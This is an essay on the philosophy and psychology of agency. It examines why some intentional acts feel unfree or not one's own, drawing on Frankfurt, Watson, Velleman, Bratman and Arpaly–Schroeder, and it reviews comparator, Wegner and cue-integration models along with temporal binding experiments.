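Hieronymi distinguishes what is uncertain from what our decisions cannot affect. A person with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever they do, doesn't know what will happen and has nothing to decide. The person who will adopt the child is sure of the outcome and also sure that it depends on their decision. One can doubt whether anybody is quite certain of a momentous decision on a friend's word, but the distinction holds either way. Hieronymi is writing about when it is reasonable to make a decision, not about how deciding feels. Still, the patient's uncertainty gives them no feeling of freedom, and it is hard to see why confidence should take that feeling away from the adoptive parent.

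People can lose the feeling of freedom when they let a prediction stand in for a decision. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. When his friend suggests savings or home repairs, he agrees that these would be better, but explains that he is only predicting, as anyone who knows him would. He is speculating about his own conduct instead of deciding what to do. The difference between predicting and deciding may explain why the forum participants quoted earlier disagreed. The one who would feel unfree with a complete table of their own responses was imagining evidence about themselves, whereas the one who expected to buy groceries on the way home was describing a plan.

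A more careful ignorance account keeps uncertainty but adds a belief about control. Kapitan (1986) argues in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* that people take an option to be open if they presume that they would take it if and only if they chose to, and that nothing they believe settles whether they will. His hiker at a fork in the path meets both conditions, but Nadia, in an ice cream shop, fails the second. She believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it, but she is sure she won't choose it, because she dislikes the taste and it gives her a rash. Kapitan's account can explain why she never deliberates about chocolate. But we wouldn't expect Nadia to feel unfree as she walks past it, which suggests that deliberating and feeling free have different conditions.

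### Ordering an ice cream

David Velleman's article *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) suggests how the future can seem open to people who know what they will do. A participant in the forum thread *How would not having free will feel to you?* illustrated the idea with a customer ordering ice cream who likes chocolate and raspberry about equally.

1. People want to know what they are doing as they do it, perhaps without being aware of wanting this. So they have some motive to do what they expect of themselves.
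2. If the customer expects to say "chocolate", this motive is added to their liking for chocolate. It tips the balance, and they say "chocolate".
3. If they had expected to say "raspberry", the same motive would have tipped the balance the other way.
4. The customer knows all this. So they know that whichever of the two they expect, they will turn out to be right.
5. Velleman thinks that a decision is an expectation of this sort. It makes itself true, and the person understands that it does.

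The customer is therefore entitled to expect either flavour. Velleman calls this entitlement epistemic freedom, and he thinks people mistake it for the world itself leaving both outcomes possible. Holton's lecture handout *Free Will XV* quotes Velleman's contrast between the two. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not fix it. It is epistemically open if they do not fix how we must describe it to be right.

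Someone can feel free even when they know what they will do. Velleman adapts a case of Anscombe's in which a doctor announces where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse goes wherever the doctor says. Even if the doctor has conclusive evidence of what he will announce and where the nurse will go, he would still have been right if he had named another ward. In the same way, a customer who has ordered chocolate every week for ten years can be sure of ordering it today, even though expecting to order raspberry would have led them to order raspberry.

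Fernandes's first main objection is that the entitlement also covers expectations that aren't decisions. If a woman's partner tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes it, her belief may make itself true in the same way, though she has only accepted a prediction. The second, more serious objection is that you may not be justified in forming a belief even if it will be justified once you hold it. Fernandes imagines a boy, Carlo, who has noticed that he gets whatever he expects from Santa, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he comes to expect a toy bear, he will be right. But before he expects anything, he has no grounds for picking the bear over any other toy. Fernandes thinks that Velleman tacitly assumes people can believe things at will, and that an ignorance account is more promising.

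These objections damage Velleman's theory of what a decision is, but they do less damage to the simpler idea within it, that the customer will have whichever flavour they settle on and knows this. That idea also distinguishes the customer fairly well from the three unfree people. The woman expected to stay calm, but expecting it did not keep her calm. The clerk cannot make herself approve the next file by expecting to, since what she does depends on what is in the file. And if the man at the cash machine is frightened enough, expecting to refuse would not make him refuse.

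The man who hesitates for half a minute is a harder case if settling on either course would be enough to make him take it. He then has epistemic freedom over both courses but still does not feel free.

### "Here I stand"

In 1521 Martin Luther refused, before the emperor and an assembly at Worms, to take back what he had written. According to tradition he ended with "Here I stand, I can do no other," but historians doubt this because the sentence comes from an early printed version and is missing from the records made at the hearing. Whether or not he said it, people who have faced a hard moral choice often say afterwards that they could not have done anything else, as a participant in the forum thread remarked.

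Daniel Dennett used Luther's sentence in *Elbow Room* (1984) to argue against the view that people act freely only if they could have done otherwise. He is willing to suppose that Luther's conscience really made it impossible for him to recant. Even so, Luther was taking full responsibility, while the man at the cash machine uses nearly the same words, "I had no choice", to explain why nobody should blame him.

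Two years earlier, in *The Importance of What We Care About*, Harry Frankfurt used Luther to illustrate what he calls volitional necessity. Some people care about a thing in such a way that they cannot bring themselves to act against it. They may have the strength and the opportunity, but the alternative is unthinkable to them. They also don't want to be able to act against it, which Frankfurt thinks is why they don't experience the necessity as an outside force. He thought it could even be liberating.

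This is awkward for Velleman as well as for the ignorance account. Fernandes notes that people who are very strongly inclined towards one option may not be able to rely on an expectation of doing the other to make them do it. Velleman accepts that, in that case, they cannot decide on the act they are so inclined towards. So if Luther could do no other, he had no epistemic freedom, like the terrified man, yet few people would deny that the act was his own.

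Frankfurt can only partly explain the difference between them. If the robber is holding the man's daughter, leaving her in danger is unthinkable to him. He hands over the money because of what he cares about most, and he wouldn't want to be someone who could refuse. This looks like volitional necessity, yet he still feels forced, perhaps because someone else is using what he cares about.

It is also unclear whether people in Luther's position feel free in every sense. They have authorship, because the act comes from them. But they deny that they could have chosen anything else, which on Toida's view means they do not feel free at all. Someone may be proud of such an act without having felt they had any choice.

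### Improvisers

Other people feel free with very little foresight. A jazz pianist improvising a solo usually can't say what she will play eight bars later, and may discover a phrase only as she hears it. If acting freely meant knowing in advance what one will do, she would be less free than a pianist who plays from a score.

Anscombe's followers reasonably answer that people know what they are doing under some descriptions and not others. An improvising pianist knows that she is taking a solo over particular chords and answering the drummer, but she doesn't know in advance which notes she will play. Ordinary conversation is similar, since most people know what point they are making when they start a sentence but haven't chosen its last word.

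But this answer complicates the case of the woman's quarrel. People normally hear their own words for the first time as they say them, so that cannot be what made hers feel foreign. She may also have known, under some description, that she was arguing with her brother about the house. The pianist had set out to let phrases come to her and can use one that surprises her, whereas the woman had set out to stay calm.

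## What does the philosophy of action say is missing when an act is intentional but not one's own?

The woman who shouted at her brother was angry, wanted to hurt him, and said something she knew would hurt. According to the theory most philosophers of action start from, this is enough to make an act intentional. The theory does not explain why her words should seem less her own than an ordinary request would.

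It comes from *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, a 1963 article that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. When people act for a reason, he argued, two things are true of them:

1. They have a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind. It may be a lifelong principle or a passing whim.
2. They believe that this act is of that kind.

Someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls this pair of attitude and belief her primary reason, and says it causes the act. He needs the causal claim because people often have reasons they don't act on. A man who wants more exercise may walk to work only because he missed the bus. Davidson thought nobody had explained the "because" in "he walked because he wanted exercise" without treating it as causal.

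A person can have a favourable attitude towards an act without approving of it. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint, and even when he gives in he may not believe it is worth doing. In another, you make me angry and I suddenly want to hurt your feelings.

The attitude and the belief must also cause the act in the right way. In a 1973 essay Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to drop the man, but he didn't do it intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could define "the right way" without using the notion of intention.

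A. I. Melden had objected that if desires caused our conduct, each of us would be a "helpless victim" of what happens in us. Davidson replied that a cause does not need an agent to produce it. Some causes are states of the person who acts, and because those states are also reasons, the acts they cause are free and intentional.

### A friendship ends

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman describes a man to whom Melden's phrase does seem to apply. The man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend makes some offhand comments, the man's replies get sharper and louder, and they part in anger. Later he realizes that, in the weeks before the meeting, his grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision made his replies so sharp.

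In this case, unlike the climber's, nothing interferes with the normal working of the causes. The man's desires led to a decision, which led to what he said. But he may well think that the decision formed in him without his making it. Velleman has him conclude that it was his resentment speaking, not he.

Davidson could accept that the man discovered his motive late. He grants that people can be wrong about why they act. Someone who poisons Charles to spare him pain, but also wants him out of the way, may be mistaken about which motive led to the act. Velleman objects that the causal story includes a grievance, a decision and some words, but nobody who ends a friendship. In a 2004 reply to critics, *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he blames Davidson for confusing acting out of a motive with acting on something one treats as a justification, since people can act out of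 a motive without treating anything as a justification.

The same difficulty arises without anger in the benefits office. The clerk refuses a claim because the file is marked "refuse", and she doesn't care either way. A colleague with a similar file thinks the claimant obviously deserves the money, but refuses it because she has two children and can't afford to lose her job. Each wants something, believes that clicking "refuse" will get it, and clicks for that reason, yet either might say that the refusal wasn't really hers.

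### Desires about desires

Frankfurt had proposed an answer twenty years earlier, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. People also have desires about their desires, and when someone wants a particular desire to be their will, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He imagines three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible.

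The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it every time. The second addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may be clever about getting the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to want it, and if he also wants to abstain, he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug because he wants it, and the desire is literally his own. But he has sided with his wish to abstain, which makes that wish "more truly his own". Frankfurt calls this identification, and thinks it allows the addict to say meaningfully that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The willing addict can't say this, because he wants the craving to win. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, even though he would have taken it whatever he wanted his will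 to be.

Frankfurt extended the idea to emotions in *Identification and Externality*, an essay in the 1988 collection *The Importance of What We Care About*. When a man's leg jerks in a spasm, the movement is his, since it is nobody else's, but he is passive toward it. Frankfurt thinks that people are passive in the same way toward some events in their minds, and he calls these events external. He describes a man who starts to fling dishes and abuse at his companion in the middle of a friendly conversation. When the fit passes, the man says that the feelings came from nowhere and that he wasn't himself. He may be making a shabby excuse, but Frankfurt thinks the words could also be accurate.

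Frankfurt's account fits the man who lost his friend fairly well. He went to the meeting to make peace and presumably wanted that wish to prevail, so his resentment was external to him. But the account is wrong about the reluctant colleague. She acts on her wish to keep her job, and she would not want to be someone who gives up a salary over one claim. Like the willing addict, she has the will she wants, yet she says the refusal isn't hers. Frankfurt wrote separately about threats, and argued that a victim may not want the wish to escape harm to be what moves him. His later view doesn't solve the problem, since Holton's lecture notes on it describe identification as accepting a desire, which one can do without endorsing it, and the colleague certainly accepts her wish to stay employed.

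The indifferent clerk resembles the wanton. Frankfurt says that a wanton's will is neither the one he wants nor one he wants to be without, and that he lacks freedom of the will "by default". Adults can be wantons about some desires and not others, so the clerk may care a great deal about her motives at home. But a wanton has no reason to feel estranged from what he does, because he has no preference about which desire moves him. Frankfurt therefore hasn't explained why the clerk might feel that the refusals have nothing to do with her.

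### Why should the higher desire be mine?

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objects that a second-order volition is simply another desire. The unwilling addict craves the drug and also wants not to act on the craving. These two desires conflict, and we still need to know why the second is the one that represents him. He might not care whether it wins, and would then be a wanton about his second-order volitions. If we answer that he also wants to have the second desire, we can ask the same question about this third desire.

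Frankfurt anticipated this and said that when someone identifies "decisively" with a desire, no further questions about higher desires remain. Watson replies that this rules out the questions without giving a reason, unless decisive commitment is what matters. In that case we don't need the hierarchy, since people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. Someone deciding what to do asks which course is most worth taking, not which of her desires she would like to act on. Frankfurt also suggested that decisions, unlike desires, can never be external. But the man who lost his friend made an external decision, if his own description of it is right.

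For Watson, the difference lies in where a motive comes from. Appetites and passions give people desires that don't depend on what they think good. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. People's values are the principles and ends they would defend as part of a good life when calm and not deceiving themselves. They act freely when they act on these values. When some other desire moves them instead, their own will keeps them from doing what they value.

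This improves on Frankfurt's treatment of anger, because it doesn't require people to have a view about their resentment while they are shouting. It also allows for the fact that angry people often briefly believe the other person deserves it. Watson notes that some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last. Watson would ask what the man thought of the friendship the week before and what he thinks of it now.

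But suppose that the man, on reflection, is glad. The friendship had been bad for both of them for years, and in any calm moment he would have defended ending it. What he did agrees with his values, yet he didn't end the friendship in the way he would have if he had made up his mind and told his friend. It is more as if someone else had written and sent a letter he had been meaning to write. So acting in line with one's values isn't enough. Nor does it seem necessary, as Watson later conceded. A woman who thinks she ought to go home may still stay at a party until three and throw herself into it completely.

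Watson's account also has trouble explaining the benefits office cases. The reluctant colleague has judged that, all things considered, she should refuse the claim, and she acts on that judgement. The indifferent clerk thinks it is worth doing her job, and she does it. Each woman's motives agree with her values, so by Watson's standard nothing is missing.

### The wish to act for reasons

Velleman thinks the causal account of action needs one more motive, one that the person can't disown. He argues that when we deliberate, we stand back from our desires, judge which of them gives us the best reason to act, and then add our own support to it. In his view, the motive that plays this role is the wish to act in accordance with reasons.

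1. Someone has several motives that conflict.
2. She considers which of them gives her the strongest reason to act.
3. Her wish to act for reasons adds its force to that motive, which may have been the weaker one until then.
4. She can stand back from any of her ordinary desires and ask whether to act on it. If she tried to do this with the wish to act for reasons, she would be asking whether she had a reason to act on it, and that same wish would be moving her to ask.

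Velleman holds that an agent takes part in an action through her desire to act for reasons. She can lose this desire, for instance by falling asleep or flying into a rage, but she can't reject it while she is deliberating, and this stops the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's account. In Velleman's example of a man who ends a friendship during a quarrel, resentment produced the decision without involving this desire, so the man took no part in it.

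Velleman designed the account to fit that man. But it makes the reluctant colleague a model agent. She has considered the claimant's need, her children and her chances of finding other work, and has acted on the reason she thinks is strongest. Her refusal therefore counts as fully her own, and it is hard to find anything missing in how she reached it.

The indifferent clerk is a difficult example because she may be no different from most people on most days. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, describes a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching the bus. She hardly deliberates and expresses no deep values, but nobody would say she was alienated from buying the paper. If the clerk's refusals aren't her own because she didn't weigh any reasons, then buying the paper wasn't this woman's own act either.

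Hornsby also doubts that anything is missing from the causal story in the way Velleman supposes. An action, she says, just is a person's doing something, so the person is there in every case. The man's resentment is his, even if he wishes it weren't. She contrasts his case with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a patient's hand moves against the patient's will. Unlike the sharp replies, those movements can't be explained by what the patient thinks or wants. In her view, the mistake is to start with a chain of mental events and then look for a person among them, because adding another event can't supply what the chain left out.

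She would rather say that people can fall short of an ideal agent in many ways, such as lacking self-control, failing to understand themselves, or acting half-heartedly. This fits the three cases better than a single missing ingredient does, since the man didn't know what he was up to, the colleague knows exactly, and the clerk knows but hardly minds. But it leaves open which of these failings make people disown what they did. People often do chores half-heartedly, for example, and still regard the act as their own.

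### Policies

Michael Bratman looks instead at what holds a person's life together over time. In a series of essays, including *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from the fact that people make plans and adopt general policies, such as never driving after a drink. Some policies are about which desires to count as reasons. A woman may still envy her sister but have resolved years ago to give envy no weight in her decisions. Bratman thinks such policies represent the person, provided they don't clash with her other policies of this kind.

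He thinks they have this authority because they connect what a person did last year with what she is doing now and what she means to do next. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke think that connections like these are much of what makes someone the same person over time. He hopes to avoid Watson's objection because, on his account, the authority doesn't come from their being higher than the desires they concern.

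Bratman can explain why resentment didn't represent the man who lost his friend if the man had long ago decided to give old grudges no weight. But many people have no policy about grudges. If the man had never thought about them, he had no policy that either opposed or supported his resentment.

The indifferent clerk may well have a policy, since for eleven years she has treated the instruction on the file as the only consideration that counts, and this has never conflicted with anything else she has resolved. On Bratman's account, her refusals therefore seem highly self-governed. He could reply that she merely complies, as drivers stop at red lights, without having resolved anything about her reasons. That may be true, but drivers don't usually feel that stopping at a light has nothing to do with them. The reluctant colleague may also have a settled policy, that of putting her children first,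 and if so, her refusal follows from it.

### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt, Watson, Velleman and Bratman disagree about which part of the mind represents the person, but all of them look for it in what the person accepts, values or decides. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) that this is a mistake, using Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* as their main example.

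Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. His conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men hunting runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them, can't get the words out, and says "white". He then tricks them into believing there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he is ashamed and thinks he was too weak to do right.

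Huck acts against his own considered judgement. If his judgement represents him, he saved Jim through a lapse and deserves no more credit than for a lucky accident. But most readers think lying to the two men was the best thing Huck had ever done, and the truest to him.

Arpaly and Schroeder explain this by how well a motive is integrated into the whole person. On their view, an attitude is well integrated if it is deep, meaning that it strongly influences what else the person does and thinks, and if it doesn't conflict with other deep attitudes. The better integrated the motive, the more credit or blame the person deserves for acting on it, whether or not they approve of the motive. Huck's liking for Jim has affected how he talks to him, what he notices and what he finds he can't do, while his belief in the rights of slave owners has had much less influence on how he lives.

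Watson has a partial defence, since he recognizes that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that sound like values but aren't. Someone may feel that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty about it, while seeing no justification for staying married. Huck's conscience is different, because he can't see anything wrong with the rule he has broken and would defend it if asked in a cool moment.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, also counts spontaneous reactions as part of the person. He imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter, but they never occur to him when he makes plans with other people. He has therefore trained himself to stop and consider them before he agrees to anything. Scanlon thinks his wife could reasonably wish that he didn't need the reminder. His forgetfulness is a fact about him, even though he disapproves of it and corrects for it every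 time.

Arpaly and Schroeder's account distinguishes between two angry men whom Frankfurt treats alike. The man who flung the dishes did so in a fit that, as far as anyone could tell, was connected to nothing else in his life. The man who lost his friend had been collecting grievances for weeks, and they affected how he heard a harmless remark. The quarrel may have expressed him better than his plan to make peace did. In the benefits office, the clerk's refusals express how little the claimants matter to her. The colleague's refusals express only part of her, because her sympathy for the claimant is also deep.

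The account does less well with people who reject something deep in themselves. One of Watson's examples is a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. The inclinations may be strong and lifelong, and affect much of what he notices and avoids. If they run deeper than his religion, the account implies that he is mistaken about who he is. Some people would agree, but others would object to letting the strength of a desire decide who he is.

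### Being one's own and feeling one's own

Arpaly and Schroeder are asking when people deserve praise or blame. Scanlon points out that philosophers who discuss whether a desire "belongs" to someone may be asking whether we can judge the person by it, or whether it is fully the person's own, as part of who they are. He thinks Frankfurt's interest moved from the first question to the second over twenty-five years. How it feels to act on the desire is a third question, and the answers to the three don't always agree.

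| | Does the person stand behind the act? | Does the act express what the person cares about? | Does it feel like the person's own act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Huck lies to the two men** | No | Yes, very much | Yes, and he is ashamed of it |
| **The man ends his friendship** | Not when he thinks it over | Probably | Not when he thinks it over |
| **The colleague refuses a fair claim** | Yes, given her situation | Partly | Hardly |
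| **The clerk refuses a claim** | Neither yes nor no | Yes, in that she doesn't care | Faintly |

Huck thinks that he lied to the men and shouldn't have. The colleague thinks that she was right to do as she was told, but says that it wasn't her doing. So whether people support an act doesn't determine whether they feel that it was theirs. An account of identification must explain both cases to account for this feeling too.

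Velleman's later work comes closer to capturing the feeling of agency. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, gives the example of someone who is sobbing uncontrollably, gets a grip, and then settles down to have a good cry. The tears and the grief may be the same as before, but he argues that the person is now aware of the grief and sees crying as something that makes sense in light of it. He uses this to distinguish an action from behaviour that is out of someone's control, but it also plausibly describes how the crying comes to feel like something one is doing.

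If that is right, the man could have made the quarrel his own halfway through. He would have had to notice that he was angry about more than the matter at hand, and carry on because he wanted to have it out. The same remarks would then have felt like his. But this account doesn't explain the colleague's case, because she fully understands both her motives and her refusal.

We also don't know what the man felt at the time. He hadn't yet noticed the decision that drove his replies, so he can't have felt that it was foreign to him. He may have felt entirely himself while he was talking, and more articulate than usual. If so, his remark about his resentment is what Synofzik and colleagues would call a judgement of agency, which he reached later by working out what must have caused his behaviour. The woman who shouted at her brother noticed something wrong as the words came out, which is closer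 to what they call a feeling.

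## How does the sense of agency arise, and can it be measured?

Some psychologists trace the sense of agency to the signals that control movement, which could explain why the woman felt something go wrong while she was shouting. Others think people infer agency from what they were thinking and what else was happening. That would fit the case of the man who disowned his quarrel with his friend only later.

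### Predicting the result of a movement

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls the body. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, explain it with the example of someone switching on a light:

1. The person wants the light on, and the brain works out a motor command that should bring this about.
2. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it goes to what researchers call a forward model.
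3. The forward model predicts what the person will see and feel if the command works.
4. The hand moves, and the actual sensations arrive.
5. The brain compares them with the prediction. If they nearly match, the person feels that they did it. The bigger the mismatch, the weaker the feeling.

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* points out that predictions are useful for movement in any case, because a system that waited for sensations would correct errors too slowly. The model also fits a good deal of evidence. According to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026), people consistently report less agency when experimenters delay or distort what they see of their own movements. The model also accounts for why a man who stumbles because somebody shoved him does not feel that he caused the stumble, since he sent no command from which his sensations could be predicted.

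Grünbaum and Christensen object that if the brain subtracts the prediction from the sensation, a perfect match leaves no difference, and it is hard to see how the absence of a difference could produce a feeling. The model's defenders can answer that the feeling of agency is usually faint. According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people seldom have an intense experience of agency but clearly notice when an action goes wrong. On this reading, the comparator explains why the feeling breaks down better than it explains the feeling itself.

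The comparator doesn't explain the breakdown in the quarrel, though. The words the woman shouted came out as her brain had commanded, so the comparator should have found no error. The clerk's mouse also does what she expects all day.

Schreiner and colleagues think the brain compares what happens with the person's goal and needs no forward prediction. Goal and prediction normally agree, since people choose movements they expect to succeed. To separate them, the researchers hid participants' arms under a cloak and had them flick a pen across a tablet, which moved an invisible cursor towards a target on a screen. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but some of the colours were false, so someone who had narrowly missed might see green. Participants felt more responsible for a green target than for a red one, whether or not they had hit it. Under the comparator model, they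 should have felt more responsible when the colour agreed with what their hand had done.

Each of the two experiments had only sixteen participants, and the comparator model might still explain the results if a forward model is too crude to register a narrow miss. The second experiment allowed larger misses and got the same result, but people also like to take credit for success, which could make a green target feel more like their own work. If goals do matter most, the quarrel is easier to understand, because the woman's goal was to stay calm and her words were far from calm.

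### A thought that seems to be the cause

Wegner thought that people infer their own agency in much the same way as they infer that one billiard ball has moved another. He imagines a tree branch that always moves just after you think of it moving. You would soon feel that you were moving it. In a theory he published with Thalia Wheatley in 1999, people feel that they have willed an act when a thought about the act meets three conditions:

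- **Priority:** the thought comes shortly before the act.
- **Consistency:** the thought fits the act.
- **Exclusivity:** no other cause is in view.

The feeling of having moved the branch would disappear if it moved before you thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if you noticed a squirrel on it that could have moved it. The principles also explain why people felt that they were moving another person's hands when they heard each movement announced beforehand. The announcement made them think of the movement just before it happened.

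Wegner agreed with Spinoza that people don't know the real causes of what they do, and he concluded that conscious will is an illusion. But in his theory, people must also have an accurate preview of an act to feel that they willed it. The three principles also allow for thoughts to cause acts, and people who used them as clues could judge correctly almost every time whether their thoughts had done so.

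A preview of an action isn't enough to make people feel that they are doing it, either. A hypnotist who tells people that their arm is growing heavier gives them a clear idea of what is about to happen, and many of them then feel the arm sink by itself. Wegner remarks that their idea is an expectation ("My arm will fall") and not an intention ("I will lower my arm"). A tennis player who predicts that she will lose differs in the same way from one who has decided to lose.

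Wegner's theory explains the familiar cases better than the comparator model does. The woman had no thought of shouting before she shouted. The man at the cash machine thought of typing his code before he typed it, but the robber standing behind him was an obvious rival cause, as is the instruction on the clerk's screen. The theory fits the improvising pianist less easily, because she may discover a phrase only as she hears it and still feel that it is hers.

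### Weighing the cues

Each theory seems to be right about some cases, which suggests that the brain may use both kinds of information. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow an idea from research on perception. People who judge an object's size by both sight and touch rely more on whichever is less noisy at the time, so they rely more on touch when experimenters blur the picture.

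Suppose that there are two cues, that each gives an estimate *S* of how far I was the agent, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely), and that each has a typical error *σ*. The reliability of a cue is 1/*σ*². The combined estimate is

*S* = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂, where *w*₁ = (1/*σ*₁²) ÷ (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²) and *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁.

With more cues, each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. In a hypothetical example, a colleague and I each have a switch, and a lamp comes on as I press mine.

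- My movement signals suggest that I did it (*S*₁ = 0.9) and are precise (*σ*₁ = 0.1), so their reliability is 100. I also see my colleague's finger on the other switch, which suggests that I probably didn't (*S*₂ = 0.3), but this cue is vaguer (*σ*₂ = 0.2) and has a reliability of 25. The weights are 100/125 = 0.8 and 25/125 = 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. I feel that I lit the lamp.
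- Now my fingers are numb with cold, and the error in my movement signals rises to 0.4. Their reliability falls to 6.25, the weights change places, and the estimate drops to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The cues point the same way as before, but I am no longer sure that I did it.

The combined estimate is also more precise than either cue alone. In the first case, its typical error is 1/√125, or about 0.09.

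Moore and Fletcher prefer a Bayesian version, which adds what the person believed beforehand. If that belief also has an estimate and an error, it behaves like a third cue. A firm expectation that nothing here is up to them (0.2, with an error of 0.1) would lower the person's estimate in the first case from 0.78 to 0.52, even with good signals from the hand. Perhaps eleven years of following instructions have given the clerk an expectation like this.

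Moore and Fletcher cite as evidence experiments in which seven patients had parts of their brains stimulated during surgery. Stimulating the inferior parietal cortex made them feel an intention to move, and a stronger current convinced them that they had moved when they hadn't. Stimulating the premotor cortex made them move without feeling that they had. The comparator model can't easily explain the false belief of having moved, because there was no movement to compare with a prediction, and neither can Wegner's theory, because there was no act for a thought to explain. On the cue account, a strong internal signal was enough to produce the belief. The patients couldn't see their limbs, and Moore and Fletcher would expect seeing them to weaken the illusion.

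The evidence is indirect, and a better test would vary the reliability of two agency cues separately. Until researchers measure reliability independently, they can explain almost any result by assuming suitable weights.

### Choosing easily

The comparator operates once the movement is under way, but people also seem to get a cue to their agency while they are still selecting an action. In experiments of the kind Grünbaum and Christensen cite, an arrow flashes on a screen too briefly for participants to notice, and they then press a left or right key, which makes a colour appear. When the arrow points the same way as the key they press, they feel more control over the colour, although the arrow has no influence on it. The matching arrow apparently makes the key easier to select, and this ease increases their feeling of control.

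*Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* reports related experiments that made selection harder by creating conflict between responses. A brain signal that accompanies this conflict varied with people's judgements of agency, and in other tasks the same signal varied with their confidence. It is still unclear whether all the ways of disrupting selection act on a single cue.

These findings are a problem for the view that people feel freest when they are most torn. But they concern the feeling of control over an effect, and a person can feel in control without feeling free. A man who hands his money to a robber at once because he sees no alternative selects his action very easily, but he may not feel free.

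In all these theories, accurate prediction tends to strengthen the sense of agency, whether the prediction is a forward model's estimate of a sensation or a thought that previews the act. On the ignorance account, by contrast, people feel free when they can't tell what is coming. The two don't directly contradict each other, because the ignorance account is about not knowing one's own choice, while most agency research is about whether people can predict the choice's effects. For example, someone may know exactly what each key does without knowing which one they will press.

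### Asking people, and timing them

Researchers can measure the sense of agency by asking people to rate it, but people's answers depend on how they understand the question, and they may claim credit for what turns out well. The feeling is also so faint that attending to it may change it. Many researchers have therefore looked for a measure that doesn't require people to think about agency.

Temporal binding seemed to provide one. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced it in 2002, in an experiment that Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*. It uses a clock face with a fast-moving hand:

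1. The participant watches the clock, presses a button at a moment of their own choosing, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later.
2. On half the trials they report where the clock hand was when they pressed, and on the other half where it was when the tone sounded.
3. In separate baseline trials, the press or the tone occurs alone, and they report its time.
4. The researcher subtracts the baseline reports from the others.

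When people pressed a key that produced a tone, they reported the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each occurred alone, so the two seemed closer together in time. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch before the tone, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. A click with no movement produced no shift. Haggard and his colleagues concluded that the brain binds intentional actions to their effects, and that this binding could be used to study the experience of action.

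In Cao's *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgement* (2023), participants judged when a sound occurred using a clock hand that took 1.8 seconds to go round. On average, they placed the sound 34 milliseconds too late when a computer played it and 79 milliseconds too early when their own keypress triggered it, a shift of 113 milliseconds. The shift in the judged time of the keypress, which Cao measured in another experiment, was only 24 milliseconds.

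Other researchers do without the clock and ask participants how long the gap between press and tone lasted. Participants give a number or hold down a key for the same length of time, and a shorter answer counts as stronger binding. Either way, binding is measured as a difference between conditions. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) warns that underestimating a gap does not by itself show binding, since people misjudge short gaps for many reasons.

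Binding does respond to prediction. In one experiment that Moore and Fletcher report, the tone followed the press either usually or only sometimes. When the tone usually came, expecting it was enough to make the press seem later, even on trials without a tone. When it came only sometimes, the press seemed later only if the tone sounded, as if the brain were revising the time afterwards.

### Binding without an intention

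In 2009 the psychologist Marc Buehner, working with Gruffydd Humphreys, found no binding when people acted intentionally but their action didn't cause the later event. In 2012 Buehner did find binding when a machine pressed the button. Both results suggest that binding depends on whether one event seems to cause the other, not on whether anybody intended it.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to test whether binding depends on intention. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a replay of a virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. They judged the gap before a tone to be as short when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves, but they reported more agency when they pressed it. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding reflects how the brain joins a cause to its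 effect across the senses, with or without an intention.

In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) repeated the study three times, with 26 people each time, and did not get the same result. The real gaps were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, which average about 467. The table gives the average estimates in milliseconds.

| | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Saw it move by itself |
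|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| **Experiment 2** | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| **Experiment 3** | 378 | 410 | 411 |

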